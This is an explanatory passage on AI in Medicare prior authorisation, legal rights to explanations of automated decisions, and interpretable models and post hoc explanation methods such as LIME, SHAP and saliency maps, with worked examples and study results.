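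The delays affected patients, although the records cannot show how many suffered lasting harm. Doctors who answered a feedback form about Innovaccer, the Ohio company, described patients in tears from pain while they waited. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a New Jersey doctor said that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time the approval came. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. Hanson also notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

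According to EFF, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The pilot is meant to stop wasteful treatment, so some denials are expected, and only a check of individual cases could show how many were wrong. Approvals are also hard to interpret, because Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

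The most widely quoted figures come from Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. That would mean reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%, and left 16% of all requests denied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) presents the figures alongside the records released in October and treats the 62% as the AI's own approvals. Both figures predate that release, since EFF's complaint quoted them in March, attributing them to officials and citing the Washington Post.

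The complaint says only that 62% were "initially approved", so software may not have made all of those first decisions. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first answer was unreasonable, because a doctor may have sent a missing document afterward. The complaint compares the Texas figures with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS Innovation Center, said some difference was to be expected at the start, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

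CMS's main answer to its critics is that a human makes every negative decision. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes the agency's assurance that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations for non-payment. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* explains that a doctor can also resubmit a denied request. On paper, WISeR meets the conclusion of the due-process argument, since the AI may not deny care alone. EFF questions whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the AI.

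The released records don't settle that question. EFF asked for any tests of the AI's accuracy and bias, but its list of what it has received mentions none. The list includes contracts, status reports, quality measures and 66 companies' applications to join. The public also doesn't know how long a clinician spends on a case, or what the AI shows the clinician first. These facts would matter more to a patient than the model's source code. The patient's doctor can argue with a medical reason written by a clinician who has read the whole file, but human review adds very little if the clinician approves the AI's refusal in a few seconds.

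### What European law grants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's highest court explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

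In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could help to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude the customer's right to this information whenever a trade secret is at stake.

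This right is much stronger than the one Loomis had in Wisconsin. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did. This requirement could be hard to meet when even a model's developers cannot follow how it works.

The right applies only to automated decisions, but having a person make the final decision does not always remove the right. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

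Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers human decisions more directly. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and health services, and those used to triage emergency patients. They do not include AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient whose scan was analysed by a neural network may have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

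The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to August 2028. The earlier date applies to the systems that Article 86 covers. People probably cannot make much use of Article 86 before then, because it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system.

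Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). They have the right to receive information about the decision, put their side, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome.

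That gap covers a large share of the systems in use. At the DWP, employees decide whether to approve the advance requests that a model flags, so Article 22C probably does not apply to the refusals. It probably would not help a patient either if a consultant considered a model's advice before deciding whom to admit. A claimant could argue that the human involvement was not meaningful, but would first have to find out that the official had used a model, and how.

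Huq argues that an older rule could fill part of the gap. In the Tameside case in the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq thinks an authority that relies heavily on AI should therefore have to check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. The test is lenient, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. It would also place a duty on the authority without giving the claimant a personal right to an explanation.

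## Models that people can read directly

An agency that owes someone reasons for a decision has an easier job if people can read the model behind it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three things that calling a model interpretable can mean:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
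- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single best solution.

A logistic regression with five familiar inputs is interpretable in all three senses, and a large neural network usually in none. But interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A large decision tree, which applies a series of tests to reach a prediction, can also be hard to follow. It might contain hundreds of tests, with each case passing through only ten. A claimant could follow the ten applied to their case, but an auditor would struggle to check the whole tree.

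### Points scores, rule lists and small trees

A points score is a linear model with a few inputs and small whole numbers as weights. Here is an invented one for the risk that a ward patient will get worse:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Newly confused | 1 |
| More than 24 breaths a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen below 92% | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 2 |

The card also converts the total into a risk, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(5 − total)):

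| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Suppose a patient is 81, newly confused and breathing 26 times a minute, with normal oxygen and blood pressure. She has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, a risk of 27%. Staff can correct this score without the supplier's help. If her daughter explains that she has been confused for years, the total drops to 3 and the risk to 12%. If a nurse also counts her breathing again and gets 20, the total drops to 1 and the risk to under 2%.

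Doctors have written hundreds of such scores by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM that finds them from data. It looks for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that make this sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + λ × (number of inputs used)

λ is the penalty for each extra input, so a higher λ gives a shorter score. Restricting the score to whole numbers makes the search hard, and rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to make it less accurate. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding, removing and rounding variables.

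A rule list is a series of "if" statements that a person reads from the top. Rudin's example, from an algorithm called CORELS, predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. COMPAS, the secret score in the Loomis case, uses more than 130 items, but the rule list had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

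A short form also gives staff fewer chances to make mistakes. If they enter each item wrongly 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three items.

Anyone who reads the CORELS list will notice that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record. A court might well reject that rule even if it were accurate.

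Small decision trees have similar advantages. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard way of growing a tree, which picks one question at a time, with a method that chooses all the questions together to find the best small tree. The second method produced much smaller trees that were only slightly less accurate.

### Additive models

Points scores and straight-line formulas cannot easily represent something like body temperature, which is dangerous when it is very low and when it is very high. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

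g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

If y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to a scale on which the effects add up, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant b₀ sets the baseline, and f₁ is the curve for the first input, x₁. A person can read the model by looking at one graph per input.

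Logistic regression is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that points scores are a special case of linear models. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each of these terms as a heat map.

### The model that learned asthma was good for you

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

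Another team member's method, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without that treatment.

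The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, but they did not know what else the network had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

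An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets and fitted additive models to it. It covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and recorded 46 facts about each. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using a much larger set of modern records. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. The last two methods in the table combine many decision trees, which makes them hard to read.

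| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. Its graphs were also easy to use. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the log odds, which raises a baseline risk of 10% to about 14% if everything else is average. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers that baseline to about 8%.

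The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. A doctor could remove this effect by setting the asthma term to zero, or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

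Caruana warned in an interview with Communications of the ACM that if developers delete asthma from the records before training, the model can still learn the same pattern from related variables. In the pneumonia data, wheezing might be one of them. It is safer to leave asthma in, see how the model uses it and then correct the result.

Someone reading the graph still had to know that asthma is dangerous to spot the mistake, because nothing in the graph marked the asthma term as wrong. The data also could not show how high the risk would be without intensive care, because these patients had usually received it. A doctor who redraws the graph has to estimate that risk.

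Even the inputs were hard to interpret. The heart rate of 91% of the patients was recorded as zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The researchers discovered this only because the graph had a strange shape. The readmission model was even harder to understand because it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could take in all of them, although a doctor could look at the ones that mattered most for one patient.

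### Mistaking a readable model for a list of causes

The asthma graph described the model correctly but gave a false picture of how asthma affects people. Readable models make it easy to mistake a weight for a causal effect. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age or a weak immune system.

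A public agency could make the same mistake. Suppose a city's model shows that tenants who see a debt adviser are more likely to be evicted. Cutting the advice service for that reason would probably make things worse, since people tend to seek advice when they are already in trouble.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrate the problem with artificial data, where they knew which three variables directly affected the outcome. An additive model of those three had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced one of them with a related variable that affected the outcome only indirectly, the error rose only to 0.539. Both models were readable, but the second displayed a neat curve for the wrong variable. The paper recommends showing experts several good models instead of one.

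In *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, Liu and Yu (2026) sensibly suggest that researchers can use a model to find relationships that predict well, then test those relationships with methods designed to establish causes, such as randomised trials.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should stop using opaque models with added explanations for high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. Rudin has several objections to post hoc explanations, which methods such as LIME and SHAP produce:

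- The explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it is right for 90% of people, it is wrong for one in ten, and nobody knows which ones.
- The explanation may rely on different facts from the model. A score based on age and criminal record may look as if it uses race, because all three are correlated.
- People cannot easily combine an opaque score with what they know. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and a judge who is unaware of this cannot adjust for it properly.

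The first objection works against explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but has less force against a narrow statement such as "your score would have been lower without last year's fall", which can be exactly true even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. The third objection is partly about secrecy, since a supplier could publish the list of inputs. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if it were not proprietary.

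A neural network that looked for pneumonia in X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. Rudin concedes that an explanation of the opaque model would have exposed this, as a readable model would have. Explanations may therefore be good enough to find some faults, even if they are a poor basis for telling a defendant why he is in prison.

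Readable models take more computation and expert time to build than opaque ones, and a company will find it hard to charge for each use of a formula that fits on a card. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody be allowed to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, and a hospital could see how much accuracy it would gain by using the opaque model.

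### Why a simple accurate model often exists

Both proposals assume that readable models can often match opaque ones. Rudin's reason for expecting this is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one:

R(ε) = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

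F is the class of models under consideration, f* is the most accurate model in F, and ε is the margin. Suppose the best model misclassifies 130 of 1,000 patients. With a margin of one percentage point, the set includes every model in F that misclassifies no more than 140. The set could include both a combination of 500 trees that makes 130 mistakes and a points score that makes 138.

When data are limited, a great many models often fit them about equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists for a particular problem, or that anyone will find it in a reasonable time.

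*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested the idea on 52 public data sets. When the Rashomon set was large, most machine learning methods performed about equally well, and simple, accurate models existed. A team can rarely list the whole set, but this result suggests that it can run several standard methods first and, if they all perform about equally well, that a readable model is worth searching for. The pneumonia data fit this pattern, since the scores of the five methods in the table were within 0.015 of each other.

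A large Rashomon set has a drawback as well, because equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions.

### Tables, images, waveforms and text

The evidence for readable models is strongest for tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as age or last month's income. Most benefit files and many hospital records take this form. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference can still matter. If a complex model would find 500 extra cancers a year, a model with 90% of its power might find only 450.

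In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model and won a prize. According to Rudin, the readable models were as accurate as the black boxes.

More recently, Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular data sets. The choice of method mattered a great deal for predicting quantities. Additive models built from small trees and a method that searches for short equations did best, while plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, most of the methods performed similarly. The study did not include any opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable one. It does show that poor results from logistic regression are not enough reason to give up on readable models. An additive model might have narrowed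 the 1990s gap of 0.86 to 0.77, which came from a comparison with logistic regression.

Readable models are much harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from. But they are only partly readable, because a radiologist could see which two patches the network had matched but not necessarily why it rated them as similar.

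Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, agree with Rudin and recommend networks of this kind for medicine. They also suggest networks that identify concepts people recognise, then base the prediction on them. They concede that simple scores may not be accurate enough for complex data, and they give no figures comparing the accuracy of readable and opaque models on images. Their paper is therefore stronger evidence that readable designs exist than that hospitals could use them without losing accuracy.

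Another approach is to turn the image into a table first. The pneumonia records included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, and the readmission records included summaries of doctors' notes. A team could do the same with a heart tracing by measuring the rate and the intervals between beats. The final model is then readable, but it cannot use anything that the measurements leave out. If a neural network extracts the findings, that earlier step is still opaque. A caseworker might see that "no evidence of disability" took three points off a claimant's score, but not why the software extracted that finding from the doctor's letter.

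### Assigning unemployed people to courses

Readable models can also recommend what to do. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) studied how Switzerland might assign unemployed people to programmes such as vocational training, computer courses and language courses. They used records of 64,262 people registered as unemployed in 2003. They first used a complex model to estimate how many of the next 31 months each person would work under each option. They then searched for the small decision tree whose assignments gave the highest average estimate.

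| Way of assigning people | Average months in work (estimated) |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 |
| Small tree without sex or nationality | 17.88 |
| Opaque model choosing each person's best option | 18.17 |

Under the tree, each person worked about 0.29 months less than under the opaque model, or nine days less over two and a half years. Many agencies would accept that loss for a rule they could print in a leaflet.

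But the tree was hardly better than sending everyone on a computer course. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the best available model's improvement over a crude baseline that a simpler model achieves. Liang applies it to prediction errors, but it also works for months of employment. With the computer course as the baseline, the tree achieved (17.882 − 17.873) / (18.174 − 17.873), or about 3% of the possible gain from treating people differently. An agency that wanted a readable rule might as well have sent everyone on the computer course, if it could afford to.

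The comparison is unfair to the caseworkers, who had limited budgets and sent only about a quarter of people to any programme, whereas the other three methods sent everyone. All the figures are estimates from past records, not results of a trial.

The researchers then tried to give men and women, and Swiss and foreign citizens, more equal access to each course. They replaced facts such as earnings with adjusted values, which made the tree's questions meaningless to a reader. For this reason they distinguish a readable model from readable variables, and they converted the thresholds back into francs and years. This produced a separate set of thresholds for each of four groups, with a random draw for some people exactly on a threshold. The estimated benefit stayed at 17.88 months. A jobseeker could see that the earnings limit differed between Swiss men and foreign women, and could object to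 it.

A jobseeker could read the tree, but the estimates it is based on came from a forest of many trees. Someone sent on a computer course could find out which rule had assigned them to it, but not why the forest had estimated that the course would help people like them.

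## Explanations computed after a model has been trained

A jobseeker or a patient cannot read a neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees as a short list of rules, so developers who use these models often add a post hoc explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the opaque model makes the predictions and a simpler model supplies the explanation. Developers fit the simpler model to the opaque model's predictions, not to patients' actual outcomes.

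LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and saliency maps are especially common methods, and each can explain a single output. The first three need only the ability to submit cases to the model and read its scores, so an auditor could use them on a secret fraud model if the supplier allowed enough queries. Many saliency maps, which are mostly for images, also require the network's parameters.

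### LIME: a straight line near one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. For one patient, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the patient's record, each with some values changed at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real patient.
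4. Fit a linear model with a few inputs to the scores, so that copies with larger weights count for more.
5. Report the weights of the linear model's inputs as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty for complexity

Here z is a copy, f(z) is the opaque model's score for it, g(z) is the simple model's score and π(z) is the weight for closeness.

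Suppose a model calculates risk, in percent, as 5 + 4 × (temperature − 37)². A patient at 39°C has a risk of 21%, and a line fitted to the model's results for very similar copies of that patient rises by 16 points per degree. A patient at 35°C has the same risk, but a line fitted in the same way falls by 16 points per degree. Each line is accurate near the patient it was fitted for but gives a badly wrong risk for the other.

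The result also depends on what counts as close. If an analyst used copies spread evenly from 34°C to 40°C and gave them all the same weight, the best line would be flat, and temperature would seem not to matter. Usually no distance is obviously correct. Because the copies are random, two runs can also give somewhat different answers.

### Shapley values: sharing out the difference from a baseline

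Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. SHAP, a family of methods based on them, takes the difference between one person's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among the facts about that person. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, write that people often consider SHAP the gold standard for explaining individual predictions.

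A model might estimate a patient's risk from two inputs: whether the patient's lactate is high, which can mean that the tissues are short of oxygen, and whether the patient is over 75. The estimated risk is 10% with neither, 20% with high lactate alone, 16% with age over 75 alone, and 40% with both. For a patient with both, the method has to divide the increase of 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%, between the two inputs.

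The difficulty is that each fact's effect depends on which one the model receives first. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | Points from high lactate | Points from age over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Age, then lactate | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 17 | 13 |

The general formula for fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

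The sum runs over every group S of facts other than i, including the empty group. There are n facts in total, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only the facts in S. The factorial term in brackets is the share of orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i. In the example, this share is ½ for each group.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from other people and averages the predictions. Some of the resulting cases are impossible, such as a child with a retirement pension. The number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input. A model with 46 inputs, as many as the pneumonia records contained, has about 70 trillion groups, so for most kinds of model the software uses a sample of these groups.

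Now compare a purely additive model, in which lactate always adds 17 points and age always adds 13:

| | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| High lactate only | 20% | 27% |
| Age over 75 only | 16% | 23% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value for lactate | 17 points | 17 points |
| Shapley value for age | 13 points | 13 points |
| Risk for the patient with both, if lactate becomes normal | 16% | 23% |

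The two models differ but have identical explanations. A doctor who subtracts 17 from 40 would expect a risk of 23% with normal lactate. In the interacting model the risk is 16%, because high lactate is much more dangerous in an old patient than in a young one. The Shapley values split this joint effect between age and lactate without showing that it was joint. Each value is one fact's share of the difference, which is not the same as how much the score would change without that fact.

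Some software also reports the interaction between each pair of inputs. That would fix the problem in this example, but a model with 46 inputs has 1,035 pairs to read.

The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. An 80-year-old's age might add several points of risk compared with the average for all adults, but nothing compared with the average for a geriatric ward. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient in the data may not resemble a typical clinical case. They also warn that explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, whose predictions are often the ones doctors most want explained.

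### Saliency maps: marking parts of an image

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the score for, say, pneumonia. For every pixel, the gradient measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Maps that score each pixel separately are noisy, so many medical studies use Grad-CAM. It starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a few hundred small grids, each showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the pneumonia score depends on each grid, adds the grids together weighted by that dependence, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the X-ray. This produces a smooth patch of colour that is usually much too coarse to outline a small tumour.

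Another method covers up one region of an image at a time and records how much the model's score changes. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022) applied this to lung scans, using only 20 images. The method is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to run again for every region.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, but it does not explain why they did. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (2024) points out that basic saliency maps do not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it. If the map marks the lower left lung, a radiologist still does not know whether the network responded to a shadow, a rib or the absence of something.

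### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest case with a different result

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which change in a person's data would have changed the decision. To find one, a program searches for the changed case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and gets the other result:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the other result

The function d measures distance, and f is the model's decision. The program might change one value at a time, test the result, and keep the smallest change that works.

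Suppose an agency sends every benefit claim that scores 60 or more to its fraud team, and one claim scores 64. The search might find that the claim would have scored 58 if the agency's records showed the claimant living at her address for seven months instead of two. If she has lived there for years, she knows which record to correct.

The search might also find that the score would have been 58 if her bank account had been a year older. Both statements are true, and which change is "nearest" depends on how the programmer weighs five months at an address against a year at a bank. An agency that shows her only one is choosing which fact to draw her attention to. The search may also return a useless change, such as being ten years younger, unless the programmer rules it out.

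Counterfactuals have an advantage over the other methods because anyone with access to the model can check them without approximation, by submitting the changed case and seeing whether the result changes. They would also have distinguished the two lactate models. If the hospital's alert goes off at a risk of 20%, normal lactate would have prevented the alert in the interacting model, where the risk falls to 16%, but not in the additive one, where it stays at 23%.

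They describe only the score, however: treating a patient until the lactate is normal may or may not change the patient's chance of survival.

Babic and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of explanations, similarly recommend letting people ask for the model's output with different inputs. Their example is a decision aid that a doctor and prospective parents use together when a baby may be born at the limit of viability. The parents can see how the balance of risks and benefits shifts as the uncertain facts change, without anyone needing to describe how the model works.

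### Scrambling the network

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually determined the output. It is hard to measure because nobody has the correct explanation of a large neural network to compare with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by damaging the network and checking whether the saliency map changed.

In their parameter test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, until all of them were random. A map that explains what the network learned should change beyond recognition. In their label test, they shuffled the labels before training, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe". The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A faithful map for such a network should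 look very different from the map for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that produces crisp, attractive pictures, failed. In the parameter test, its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

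Other methods gave mixed results. After several of the model's layers had been scrambled, a person could still see a bird in the maps from a method called integrated gradients, and would probably have accepted the maps if judging by eye. But the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for the model's answer from evidence against it, had become random.

Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed in its experiments, which used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the answer. It also passed on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), by Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo. That study counted a method as passing if scrambling changed the map at least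 as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. If scrambling the network's parameters leaves a map unchanged, the map cannot be explaining what the network learned. A map that changes depends on the parameters in some way, but it could still mark the wrong places. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network, found low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling, and took this to suggest that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees", which the test cannot establish.

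### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Many medical studies instead test whether the map marks the disease. Arun and colleagues tried eight saliency methods on two public collections, one of 10,675 X-rays for collapsed lungs and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering more of the area that doctors had marked and lower scores for covering anything else.

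For comparison, they also scored a single "average" map, the same for every patient, which marked where earlier patients had tended to have the disease. As a more demanding comparison, they scored networks trained specifically to locate disease.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average map, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
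| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only saliency method that clearly beat the average map on either disease. A doctor would therefore have learned about as much from most of the others as from knowing that pneumonia tends to occur in the lower lungs. XRAI's maps best matched the doctors' markings, but the method failed the scrambling test. Its maps stayed too similar when the network's parameters were random, which means they depended only weakly on what the network had learned.

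The team also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two sets of collapsed-lung maps scored 0.643 with XRAI and only 0.176 with a method called SmoothGrad. Low scores don't necessarily mean the maps are wrong, because two equally accurate networks may use different parts of an image. But a hospital's heat maps could change after an update that leaves accuracy unchanged.

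Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to set the standard, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to measure how well humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the standard was 26.6% worse than the human group's on average, and its brightest point fell inside the right area 29.4% less often.

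Results varied widely around these averages. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung. The network detected tubes and other support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether a poor match comes from the network or the map. All tests of this kind have this problem. For the pneumonia network that relied on the word "portable", a perfectly faithful map would mark the word and get a very low score, while an unfaithful map that always marked the lungs would score well.

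More recent results differ widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard network for 3D scans. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that, across 912 lung images, the maps had an average overlap of 0.72 out of a possible 1 with radiologists' outlines, and the brightest point was in the right place 91% of the time. The few lesions the maps missed were typically under 3 millimetres across or very faint.

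In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians gave 100 chest X-ray maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, though they noticed that 9% of the maps responded visibly to artefacts. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review did not cover the maps that doctors would see when the network is wrong. The ratings show that good modern networks can produce maps that look right to specialists, but they cannot establish whether those maps are faithful.

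### When explanation methods disagree

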